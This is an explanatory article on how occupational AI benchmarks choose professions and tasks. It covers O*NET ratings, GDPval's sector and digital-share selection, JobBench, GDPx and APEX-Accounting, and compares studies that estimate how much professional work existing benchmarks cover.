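# How to Build AI Benchmarks That Cover Many Non-Manual Professions

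## What does it mean to test an AI system on a profession?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called test items, that researchers give to different AI systems under the same conditions to compare them. For many items, the makers write the correct response in an answer key beforehand, and the score is the share of items on which a system's response matches the key. An occupational benchmark takes its items from the work of particular jobs, such as law, nursing or bookkeeping. Its makers hope that employers and policymakers can use the score to judge how well a system would do that work.

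The simplest way to test an AI system on a profession is with a multiple-choice question. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a set of 480 questions on 116 occupations, includes a veterinary question based on US workplace-safety guidance that the concentration of certain anaesthetic gases should not exceed 2 parts per million over a sampling period of up to one hour. The system has to pick that limit from six options, including 1 part per million over two hours and 5 parts per million over one hour. Because the correct answer is a single letter, a program can mark the response instantly without a veterinarian, and anyone who doubts the answer key can check it against the guidance.

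MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 2020, is the early template for a question set this broad. It is organised by school and professional subjects, so it covers law as a subject but not the work a lawyer does in a week. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a high score on this kind of general benchmark does not imply that the model would help a mechanic, an accountant or a nurse with the concrete questions of the job. Testing jobs requires first a list of jobs, and then a list of what people do in them.

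### Occupations and O*NET tasks

Benchmark makers usually take both lists from the US government. The 2018 *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC) sorts all workers into 867 detailed occupations, which combine into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. It defines each occupation only briefly, so for the content of the work, makers use O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a Department of Labor database built from questionnaires to workers and occupational experts.

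O*NET divides each occupation into O*NET tasks, each a single line naming a duty. Lawyers have 22, according to *A benchmark map of the US economy* by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests for AI models. These include drafting wills and contracts and presenting evidence in court. The full text of another is "Supervise legal assistants". O*NET's *Task Statements* file, which lists all the tasks, has 18,838 rows in release 31.0, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation.

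O*NET's *Task Ratings* provides importance, relevance and frequency ratings for tasks in 911 occupations. Importance runs from 1 to 5. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. For frequency, respondents choose among the seven steps in O*NET's *Task Categories*, from "Yearly or less" through "Daily" to "Hourly or more", and the database stores the percentage who chose each step. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0. Other rated tasks are "supplemental".

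The public website shows importance on a scale from 0 to 100. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains that ratings are converted because the original scales have different ranges, so an average of 3.0 means something different on each. The conversion subtracts the scale's minimum from the average, divides by the scale's range and multiplies by 100. The core threshold of 3.0 becomes 50, and an O*NET task shown at 81 has an average of about 4.2 out of 5.

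O*NET lists 29 tasks for *Accountants and Auditors*. These six, in shortened wording, give an idea of the range. The last column is a rough classification and not part of O*NET.

| O*NET task | Importance (0–100) | Category | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confer with company officials | 83 | Core | Other people |
| Prepare adjusting journal entries | 81 | Core | Files |
| Review accounts and reconcile differences | 81 | Core | Files |
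| Inspect cash on hand, securities and checks | 81 | Core | Physical access |
| Compute taxes owed and prepare tax returns | 79 | Supplemental | Files |
| Process invoices for payment | Not yet rated | New | Files |

A test built on this list shares its quirks. Tax returns are listed as supplemental even though their importance score of 79 is far above the threshold, so they must have failed on relevance, meaning that fewer than two thirds of respondents do this work, though it matters a good deal to those who do. O*NET has also retired its separate code for accountants and merged them with auditors. The five most important tasks on the combined list are all audit work, so a benchmark maker who started from the top would end up testing auditing rather than accounting. The frequency ratings also don't measure time, so two duties can both be "Daily" when one takes a minute and the other takes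 an afternoon.

### Where non-manual work ends

Neither list marks occupations as manual or non-manual. Researchers often speak of knowledge work instead, which *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines as labour in which knowledge is both the raw material and the output. For a benchmark maker, "non-manual" has a narrower practical meaning. Work counts as non-manual if everything the worker needs and delivers can pass through a computer.

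Many occupations have tasks on both sides of that line. In O*NET's description, registered nurses develop care plans and maintain medical records, but they also administer care to ill and injured patients. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* describes surveyors as looking up land titles and writing boundary descriptions for deeds, but also gathering physical survey data. Even accountants inspect cash and examine inventory.

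It therefore makes more sense to sort O*NET tasks than whole occupations, though a single task can also combine manual and non-manual work. Surveyors verify the accuracy of their data, "including measurements and calculations conducted at survey sites". An AI system could receive the calculations as a file, but someone has to take the measurements at the site. Other work is neither manual nor available as a file, such as accountants interviewing workers about whether they record transactions properly.

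How many tasks remain depends on the filter. Hua and colleagues began with 18,796 O*NET tasks from an earlier release and kept only those from occupations that require medium to extensive preparation. After they removed another 147 tasks as out of scope, 12,464 remained, about two thirds of the total. A stricter filter, which they used to group tasks into types of activity, left 8,372, or 45%. A claim to cover "non-manual work" could defensibly rest on either figure. For nursing, such a claim covers care plans and patient records but leaves out most bedside work.

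### Closing the month's books

At the end of each month, a company's accountant closes the books. The accountant checks the ledger, which is the company's record of its transactions, against bank statements and other records, adds costs the company has incurred but not yet paid, and explains departures from the budget. Managers then rely on the final figures. A test can measure whether an AI system knows the rules for this work, whether it can produce the finished work from a company's files, or whether it can do the job month after month.

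Multiple-choice questions can test knowledge of a profession's rules. Under accrual accounting, for example, the cost of December's electricity belongs to December even if the bill arrives in January. A question can offer four months as options, and the answer key needs only one letter. AI systems have been good at such questions for years. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023, and *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as the reason to test something else.

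Accountants in an actual office have to find the documents they need, such as a bill. Benchek and colleagues, who work at Mercor and the finance-software company Ramp, had 42 accounting experts build ten companies, mostly from invented documents, and write 160 test items about them. Each company's records are frozen at a month-end close. The system receives a short request, like one a supervisor might send, and access to spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. An item requires 7.5 files on average, and the request seldom names them. The system must produce a deliverable, which is the finished product requested, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a set of corrected entries. To grade it, the experts wrote a rubric for each item, which is a list of separate criteria, 13.7 on average, that the response either meets or fails.

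One published item concerns a law firm that pays certain costs for its clients and recovers them later. The firm should have recorded these payments as an asset, but it had recorded $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an ordinary expense. The item tested whether the model would notice. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's model, found the right ledgers, confirmed that several balances agreed and caught a $2,950 labelling error. It then reported that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. It had never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees, and it took a zero balance in the asset account as a sign that nothing was missing. The response met 11 of 24 criteria. A multiple-choice question about how to treat recoverable costs would have missed this failure, because the model had already worked out the firm's rules for them.

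Marking also becomes less certain than when the answer is a single letter. An expert must decide in advance which findings matter, and then someone has to read a page of prose and decide whether it contains them. When three experts independently marked 1,687 yes-or-no criteria for Benchek and colleagues, they were unanimous on 89.2%. The benchmark leaves the routine grading to a model judge, an AI model that marks the output of other models. The judge agreed with the experts' majority 97.1% of the time.

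In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. This doesn't mean it can do 56.4% of a month-end close, because the makers deliberately kept the material on which three earlier models had scored low. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from the accounting-software company DualEntry, reports 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 78.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's own 101 accounting tasks, which also include the month-end close. Those models are newer and the tasks are probably easier, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes to the difference.

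Accountants do more than produce deliverables. They also ask the warehouse manager why the stock count is short, chase a client for a missing invoice, and decide whether the problem can wait until next month. O*NET rates how often accountants and auditors use email at 100, the telephone at 96 and face-to-face discussion at 93. Benchek and colleagues excluded every item that required a person to take part, and they acknowledge that this leaves out knowing when to ask instead of assuming, a skill staff accountants use constantly. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of audit work, likewise leaves extended conversation to later versions. Its invented clients' records may also be tidier than those of real clients, which are often incomplete or contradict each other.

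Some researchers have tried to test AI models on long stretches of work. In 2025 the research company Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software business and compared their monthly closes with those of a certified accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but that the models did worse as the year went on. Those models are now old, but scoring this kind of test is still difficult because each month starts with the previous month's closing balances. An error made in February is still in the books in June, and the grader has to choose whether to count it once or five times. When a model asks a colleague a question, there is no obvious answer key, because whether the question was worth asking depends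 on what the colleague knew and what would have gone wrong otherwise.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. An exam score of 85%, for example, is good evidence that a system knows the accrual rule but weak evidence that it can close the books. Hua and colleagues take the concept from the educational-measurement theorist Samuel Messick, who held that validity is not a property of the test itself. Michael Kane, another educational-measurement theorist, described a chain of inferences from a performance to a conclusion, each of which needs evidence. For the accountant, the inferences might be that the criteria capture the quality of the work, the items are typical of others like them, the invented company resembles a real one, and the month-end close can represent the rest of the job.

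A system can answer a benchmark question correctly without using the skill the question is meant to test. Hua and colleagues examined a question from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark that requires systems to find figures in old US Treasury bulletins and calculate with them. The grader checks only the final number. A system that had memorized the number would get the same credit as one that found the right tables, although the benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning from documents. A supervisor would also want to see the sources and the working.

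Hua and colleagues examined an item in a software benchmark that required a program to upload a particular file of user records. They made two altered versions of the correct program, one that uploaded only the first row and one that scrambled every email address. Both passed all six of the benchmark's checks. Among the 25 public items of that type, they found 13 in which a deliverable with wrong data could pass.

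Better checks would close some of these gaps, but someone has to write them for every item, so each new occupation adds to the cost. Benchek and colleagues needed 42 experts for four kinds of bookkeeping work and still left out tax and audit. At that rate, a hundred occupations would take 4,200 experts. Krishnan and colleagues used an automated pipeline to reach 116 occupations, with about four questions each, and they limit their claim to knowledge traceable to a published source. OpenAI's GDPval has experts compare deliverables from 44 occupations, which is closer to real work, but the score depends on the experts' judgement. Breadth, realism and objective scoring must be funded from the same budget, and so far most occupations have little of any of them. Mercor examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had even one O*NET task with five or more test items.

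## How are the occupations chosen?

Benchmark makers have the resources to cover a few dozen of the SOC's 867 occupations, or a hundred or so if a program writes the questions. Which occupations they choose affects the score, because AI models do much better at some than at others. Krishnan and colleagues found that the best models answered 78–80% of ORQA's multiple-choice questions correctly for healthcare practitioners, but only 36–43% for office and administrative workers. The same models would have scored considerably lower if ORQA had included more questions about office work and fewer about healthcare.

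Some makers choose by economic size. Others go by what workers want, or by where they expect AI companies to earn money.

### GDPval's sectors and occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval*, by first selecting the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Real estate was the largest at 13.8%, followed by government (11.3%), manufacturing (10.0%), professional and technical services (8.1%), health care (7.6%), finance and insurance (7.4%), retail (6.3%), wholesale (5.8%) and information (5.4%). Together these make up about three quarters of GDP. Construction, transport and education fall below the 5% threshold, which is probably why the 44 occupations include no teachers.

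Next, they assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Accountants work in almost every sector but count under professional services. Customer service representatives count under finance, and general managers count under retail.

Within each sector, they ranked occupations by wage bill, the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Where the official statistics give only an hourly wage, they multiplied it by 2,080 hours, a full year of 40-hour weeks. (This overstates the pay of actors, for example, who seldom work that many hours.) They then took the five occupations with the largest wage bills among those that a separate formula classed as "predominantly digital". Retail had only four, perhaps because no others passed that test, so the total is 44 instead of 45. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

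Five of the nine sectors show how uneven the result is:

| Sector | Share of GDP | Largest wage bill selected | Smallest wage bill selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property managers, $24.5 billion | Concierges, $1.8 billion |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $33.8 billion | Recreation workers, $11.5 billion |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2 billion | Project management specialists, $108.8 billion |
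| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323.1 billion | Medical secretaries, $37.9 billion |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477.2 billion | Private detectives, $2.4 billion |

Real estate contributes the most to GDP, but its five occupations earn only $62 billion in total, since GDP also counts rent. The five in professional services earn $741 billion. An occupation with a wage bill of $100 billion would not have been chosen in professional services, but concierges were chosen in another sector with $1.8 billion.

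The sector step adds variety. Editors ($8.2 billion in total wages) and journalists ($4.4 billion) would have had little chance of selection in a single national ranking. Wages play no part after the occupations are chosen. Each occupation has 30 test items, so concierges count as much as general and operations managers, whose total wages are 265 times as large.

### The digital share

To decide whether an occupation is predominantly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues gave its O*NET tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which labelled each one as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by their O*NET ratings. Each rating is divided by its maximum, and the weight is the average of the three:

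weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

digital share = total weight of the digital tasks ÷ total weight of all tasks

An occupation passes if its digital share is at least 60%. Frequency here is presumably the average step on O*NET's seven-step scale.

Suppose that universities employ equipment loan coordinators, an invented occupation with four tasks:

| Task | Frequency (of 7) | Importance (of 5) | Relevance (of 100) | Weight | Label |
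|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record loans and returns in a database | 6.3 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.90 | Digital |
| Answer borrowers' questions by email | 5.6 | 4.0 | 80 | 0.80 | Digital |
| Inspect returned equipment for damage | 4.9 | 4.5 | 80 | 0.80 | Not digital |
| Compile the annual inventory | 1.4 | 3.5 | 60 | 0.50 | Digital |

For the first task, the three ratings each become 0.90, so the weight is 0.90. The four weights add up to 3.00. The digital tasks account for 2.20 of that, which gives a digital share of 73%, so the occupation passes.

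The label on the last task is debatable, because the inventory ends up as a spreadsheet but someone has to walk along the shelves and count. If the model labels it "not digital", the total weight of the digital tasks is only 1.70, their share falls to 57%, and the occupation is excluded because of a task that comes up about once a year.

That duty has more than half the weight of one that comes up several times a day, because frequency makes up only a third of the formula and the seven steps of the frequency scale aren't proportional to time. Dividing by the maximum also narrows the differences, since the lowest importance rating, 1, becomes 0.2 instead of 0, and even a trivial task keeps some weight. The formula is also the same for core and supplemental tasks. As a result, the weighted digital share should usually be close to the share from a simple count of tasks. In the example, it is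 73% with the weights and 75% without them.

Real occupations have more tasks, so a single label matters less. One label moves the share by about three percentage points for accountants and auditors, who have 29 tasks, and by four or five for lawyers, who have 22. That would change the classification only of occupations near the threshold. A consistent bias in the labelling model is a bigger risk because it can change many labels at once. For example, if the model labelled every conversation as digital, the shares for many social work and management occupations would shift together.

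The paper calls tasks digital or non-digital, but OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the split as one between knowledge work and physical work. Some tasks, such as calming an angry hotel guest, are neither manual labour nor computer work. The second, broader description may explain why concierges, recreation workers and police supervisors were counted as predominantly digital. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point.

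Some ratings are also missing. When a task lacked one of its three ratings, Patwardhan and colleagues filled in the average for the occupation's other tasks. O*NET had no ratings for 32 occupations, so for those they counted tasks instead. Three of these occupations are on the final list: software developers, project management specialists, and financial and investment analysts. Software developers would surely qualify under any formula, but the inclusion of the other two depends on unweighted labels.

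Patwardhan and colleagues checked the digital share against a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on how cognitive, manual and routine their work is. Occupations with higher digital shares scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible on average, but weak evidence about occupations near the cutoff, such as those at 58% or 62%. A benchmark maker who copies the method could have several models and a person label the same tasks, and mark as borderline any occupation whose result depends on the labeler.

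### Choosing by wage bill alone

Krishnan and colleagues chose ORQA's occupations by wage bill, without GDPval's sector step. They allocated questions across the SOC's major groups in proportion to each group's share of the national wage bill. Within each group, they looked first for questions on the occupations with the largest wage bills. They say they did this so that both broad and narrow categories of work would be economically significant. They did not require occupations to be digital, so the 116 occupations include sheet metal workers and fish and game wardens.

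An occupation's wage bill is the number of people in it multiplied by their average pay. An occupation with 500,000 people earning $40,000 each has the same wage bill, $20 billion, as one with 100,000 people earning $200,000 each. A benchmark that selects occupations by wage bill therefore reflects the money at stake rather than the number of people affected.

Strict proportionality also leaves very few questions for small occupations. It would give about 40 questions to registered nurses for every one to editors. Krishnan and colleagues ran an extra round of question writing for under-represented jobs, aiming for at least three questions each, and 106 of the 116 occupations reached that number.

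The supply of documents also changed the mix of questions. ORQA's main sources, regulators and professional bodies, publish a great deal about health care and much less about farming. Healthcare practitioners have 52 questions across 13 occupations, while food preparation and serving, which employs millions of people, has one question. Benchmark makers who use total wages to plan their coverage should publish the planned and actual question counts together.

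### Choosing by what workers want

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by economic rules because they see this as "a replacement story", in which an AI system replaces the person doing the job. They prefer to test work that professionals want to hand over, so they start from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the O*NET tasks of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over.

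Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by wage bill, producing a list of 35. They then selected individual O*NET tasks that met the same threshold, that a system could do digitally, and whose results a grader could evaluate. They intend higher scores to correspond to help that workers would welcome.

This changes the duties tested as well as the occupations. Li and colleagues describe a GDPval item for reporters in which the system turns a packet of sources into an article. In the survey, reporters most wanted to delegate checking reference materials for facts. The corresponding JobBench item requires the system to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find where readings exceed the limits, identify the communities at risk and assemble an editorial package.

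JobBench has 130 such items, half of them in an easier set. On average, each comes with 3.9 files and a rubric of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria form chains, and a system earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure reached by a wrong inference earns nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code scored highest among 36 combinations of models and agent software, with 45.9% on the harder set.

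GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on JobBench, although its GDPval deliverables had matched or beaten those of human experts in 83.0% of comparisons. GDPval's score measures how often a system wins or ties in pairwise comparisons, while JobBench's measures the weighted share of rubric chains it passes. A system can therefore produce the better of two memos and still fail most of the chains.

Because the selection rule uses averages, it can exclude the work JobBench is meant to cover. If workers rate ten tasks at 2 and give a 5 to the one they all want to be rid of, the occupation averages 2.3 and the rule excludes all of its tasks, including that one.

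A later quality check has a similar effect. Li and colleagues ran several AI agents on each candidate item and kept it only if the agents together passed more than 90% of its rubric chains. This removes items with faulty rubrics, but it also removes work that people would gladly delegate but no agent could yet do, which is arguably the work a benchmark should track.

### Choosing by kind of digital work

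Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, aim to cover non-physical industries broadly rather than rank industries by economic size. They used GPT-4o mini to screen 1,016 O*NET entries for occupations whose main outputs can be produced on a computer, require expertise and can be evaluated objectively. This left 117 SOC codes, which they grouped by similarity of work into 51 fields. They added four more fields for recent kinds of digital work that the 2018 SOC doesn't describe.

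By their count, GDPval covers only 16 of these 55 fields. The comparison helps find gaps, but their own benchmark was bound to do well on it because its items were collected to fill those fields. GDPval would do better on a map of sectors by GDP.

The screen also works on whole occupations, so one that fails it takes its digital tasks out with it.

### Choosing by expected AI revenue

In *GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis rejected both GDP and O*NET as a basis for choosing occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models bring a high return, rather than from across the economy. They therefore think anyone tracking those models should test the domains where the models will matter most.

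GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment, and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Kan and colleagues deliberately leave out government, real estate, and insurance. Government and real estate are the two largest sectors in GDPval and together make up a quarter of US GDP.

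The items are very hard. When SemiAnalysis launched *GDPx*, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026). They also argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a more expensive successor.

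This is a good argument when a company is deciding whether to pay for the most expensive model. A test of routine correspondence won't help with that decision if a cheap model already handles routine correspondence well.

The argument is much weaker against GDPval as a survey of jobs. AI could transform an occupation through cheap models that bring in little revenue, and the people in that occupation would still want to know. The forecast is also uncertain, and GDPx can't test it. If insurers turned out to be among the biggest buyers of AI, no item in the benchmark would have shown that the models were ready for them.

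There is a little evidence that investors are backing AI for a wider range of occupations. Li and colleagues classified the descriptions of 2,283 AI companies backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator and compared them with research papers on AI agents. The startups focused more than the papers on the work of customer service representatives and financial managers. Customer service isn't among GDPx's domains. However, a count of startups doesn't measure revenue, and many of these companies will fail.

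GDPx's domains are also a poor guide to professions. Recursive self-improvement is a research goal and has no SOC code. Finance and law are closer to familiar occupations, but Kan and colleagues report that nearly every model scores zero on them, so these items can't yet distinguish a good legal assistant from a bad one. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, safety filters sometimes stop a model from answering, so a low score may reflect a company's policy more than its model's ability. These filters lowered the totals of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

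### What the rules leave out

Whether GDPval includes a small occupation depends largely on the wage bills of the other occupations in its sector. It includes editors because no occupation in the information sector has a very large wage bill. Actuaries would probably count under finance, where the fifth-ranked occupation, financial and investment analysts, has a wage bill of $39.7 billion.

New occupations are also harder to include because official statistics often put them in catch-all categories whose names end in "All Other". Patwardhan and colleagues dropped all 70 of these categories, including the one that contains penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. The four extra fields in Agents' Last Exam are one way to address this. JobBench includes some small occupations, such as biostatisticians and court clerks, but has only three or four items for each.

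Benchmarks vary in how well they cover middle-income office jobs. GDPval includes customer service representatives, medical secretaries and order clerks, but not bookkeeping clerks, general secretaries or data entry keyers. JobBench has all three, and 24 of its 130 items come from office and administrative work. GDPx has no domain for such jobs. Agents' Last Exam requires specialised expertise, which probably excludes much clerical work. Models did poorly on these jobs in ORQA, so a benchmark that omits them may overstate how well models do office work as a whole.

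Work outside the United States is largely missing. GDPval, ORQA, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam all rely on American classifications, and Li and colleagues say that theirs doesn't represent other labour markets or workplaces that use other languages. A German benchmark maker could repeat GDPval's steps with German wages and sector shares, but the O*NET ratings would still come from American workers. The US wage bill also leaves out work that American companies buy from abroad, such as bookkeeping done in Manila, although AI may well affect that work. GDPx doesn't use national statistics, but its legal items still have to follow some country's law.

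Patwardhan and colleagues count physical tasks when they decide whether an occupation qualifies, but exclude them from the test items. An occupation can therefore be on the list with up to 40% of its weighted tasks untested, but its whole wage bill still counts toward the $3 trillion. If registered nurses had only just qualified, very roughly $194 billion of their $323 billion wage bill would correspond to digital tasks.

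Tests of physical work are hard to add. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) surveyed robotics benchmarks and added two that describe multi-step physical work in ordinary language, but still found physical work poorly represented. ORQA covers manual occupations only through their written knowledge.

Sorting O*NET tasks before choosing occupations would avoid some of these losses. The wage bill can still determine how many items each major group receives, as in ORQA, as long as every occupation gets a minimum number.

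### Commercial interests

Several of these benchmarks come from companies with something to sell. OpenAI sells models, SemiAnalysis sells analysis, and Mercor's business is recruiting test writers. SemiAnalysis built GDPx's 206 items with 14 data companies, and nine of the 11 domains depend on a single supplier. Agents' Last Exam is led from the University of California, Berkeley, but it received financial and credit support from the data company Snorkel AI, which employs two members of its organising team.

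The scores aren't necessarily biased towards the sponsor. When OpenAI published GDPval, the best model on it was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic. Commercial interests are more likely to affect which work gets tested. An AI company benefits if people think valuable jobs are mostly digital, and a data company benefits if models fail at work for which it can supply training material. Outsiders can recompute GDPval's wage rankings from public statistics and argue about the 60% threshold, but for GDPx's 11 domains they have only SemiAnalysis's forecast.

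## How much professional work do existing benchmarks cover?

Each occupational benchmark leaves out most jobs, but another may test some of them. Researchers therefore pool the items from many benchmarks and match them to O*NET tasks to find out which work no benchmark tests. Coverage is the share of occupations, O*NET tasks or working hours for which enough test items exist. Published coverage figures vary from 5% to 85%, mostly because researchers count different things.

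### Matching test items to O*NET tasks

A model judge does most of the matching by reading each test item and listing every O*NET task that the item exercises. For the APEX-Accounting item about a law firm's recoverable costs, a judge would probably choose "Review accounts and reconcile differences" and "Prepare adjusting journal entries". The researchers then count the items matched to each O*NET task and treat the task as covered if the count reaches a threshold.

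The method comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford released in March 2026. They had GPT-5 place each benchmark item in a hierarchy of job families, occupations and O*NET tasks, and also among O*NET's 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information", which recur across occupations. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five items until new batches added little coverage, which reduced 72,342 items to 10,288.

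Three graduate students then reviewed 20 items from each benchmark. They agreed with GPT-5's job families 92% of the time and with its work activities 93% of the time. The main text describes a smaller check, with two people and 90 items, that found about 90% agreement. These figures are probably a little high, because the students judged tags GPT-5 had already proposed, and it is easier to accept a plausible tag than to choose the same one independently. Some items also have no single correct tag. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

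Mercor uses the same method for its benchmark map. It compares the judge's tags with those of human experts only on its own APEX benchmarks, so readers have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on the others.

Even a correct tag shows only that an item involves some part of an O*NET task. One O*NET task for lawyers, for example, includes documents as different as wills, leases and patent applications, yet five items about leases would be enough for the whole task to count as covered. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds that a task whose description seems to suit an AI system may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for the outcome. The one-line description that the judge reads doesn't include this information.

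### Mercor's map

Mercor's map, published in October 2026, combines 29 benchmarks and counts an O*NET task as covered if at least five items match it. It finds that 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%) are covered, and that they belong to 208 of the 923 occupations. These 208 occupations have between four and five covered tasks on average, while the average O*NET occupation has about 20 tasks, so most of their tasks remain uncovered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

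Coverage differs greatly between job families:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | All occupations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 | 36 | 81% |
| Community service | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 | 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 | 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 | 56 | 38% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 | 56 | 34% |
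| Arts and media | 13 | 40 | 33% |
| Sales | 6 | 22 | 27% |
| Science | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 | 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 | 13% |

In the other ten families, which include construction, food preparation and transport, only 15 of 382 occupations have a covered task, and six of the families have none. Much of that work is manual, so the national figure of 208 out of 923 understates the coverage of non-manual work. In the 12 families in the table, 193 of 541 occupations, or 36%, have a covered task. This figure is still rough because those families also include people who do physical work, such as surgeons and dancers.

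The SOC places legal secretaries and court clerks under office and administrative support, so the legal family's seemingly good coverage doesn't include them. Mercor found that the benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks that language models could speed up, but barely cover the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. JobBench has too few items for court clerks to bring any of their tasks to five items on its own.

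Mercor also tested whether this is part of a wider pattern. It used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a task is covered, based on the task's exposure to AI and the wage bill of its occupation. The probability rises with the wage bill. Mercor concludes that the AI community is working on the largest labour markets first, and that smaller, middle-income office jobs get too little attention.

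We would expect this pattern if benchmark makers choose occupations by wage bill, as GDPval and ORQA did. But some of the pattern may come from Mercor's selection, because Mercor chose its 29 benchmarks partly for their economic relevance and gave priority to economically valuable work.

Mercor has a commercial interest in reporting that benchmarks cover little professional work, because it sells evaluations and training data made by experts. Its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 domains. When Mercor announced new funding at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive wrote that the United States has more than 800 occupations with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

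The rules for including benchmarks also favour Mercor's own. Other benchmarks need at least 25 public items, but Mercor counts the private items in its APEX benchmarks because it has access to them. A competitor's private test of legal secretaries would therefore not change the map. Mercor does say that its results are provisional and that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, by an amount it can't determine.

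### The concentration on programming

The university researchers, who had no such product to sell, also found very uneven coverage. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps in an environment such as a web browser. The benchmarks included SWE-bench, in which models repair software; WebShop, in which they shop online; OfficeBench, in which they use office programs; and GDPval.

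The items are overwhelmingly concentrated in the computer and mathematical family, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management received 1.4% of the matches, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. A shortage of digital work can't explain these low shares, since the researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in both architecture and engineering and the legal family.

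Existing benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. A large share of items test "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Few items involve interacting with other people, although most jobs require it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the imbalance exists because benchmark makers prefer work that they can describe in a short instruction and check easily. Benchmark makers can test code automatically by running it, but they have no similar way to check a manager's decision to reorganise a team.

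The percentages depend on the sampling. The sample included 300 of SWE-bench's 2,294 items and 300 of WebShop's 12,251, but all 220 of GDPval's public items. The results therefore reflect the number of benchmarks in a field more than the number of items in each. They date from March 2026, before APEX-Accounting and GDPx appeared.

Mercor limited the number of benchmarks from each job family because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated its list, but computing still came first. The limit makes coverage of computing look lower than it is, so the gap between programmers and other professions is probably wider than the map shows.

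### Why the figures range from 5% to 85%

The following figures all describe coverage, but they differ in what they count and how many items they require:

| Source | What it counts | Items required | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Work activities | 1 | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Job families | 1 | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Mercor | Occupations with a covered task | 5 | 208 of 923 (23%) |
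| Patwardhan and colleagues | O*NET tasks, GDPval's public items | 1 | 208 of 1,470 (14%) |
| Mercor | Working hours | 5 | About 10% |
| Mercor | O*NET tasks | 5 | 924 of 18,797 (5%) |

Broad categories are easy to cover. In the March survey, only about 60 matches were enough for the whole legal family to count as covered. An occupation is a narrower category, but it counts as covered on Mercor's map even if only one duty out of 20 is well tested.

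GDPval shows the same effect within a single benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues found that its 220 public items cover 26 of the 41 work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%). Those 1,470 tasks are presumably the ones for GDPval's own 44 occupations, and the 208 covered are about 1% of all O*NET tasks. The full benchmark has six times as many items and probably covers more.

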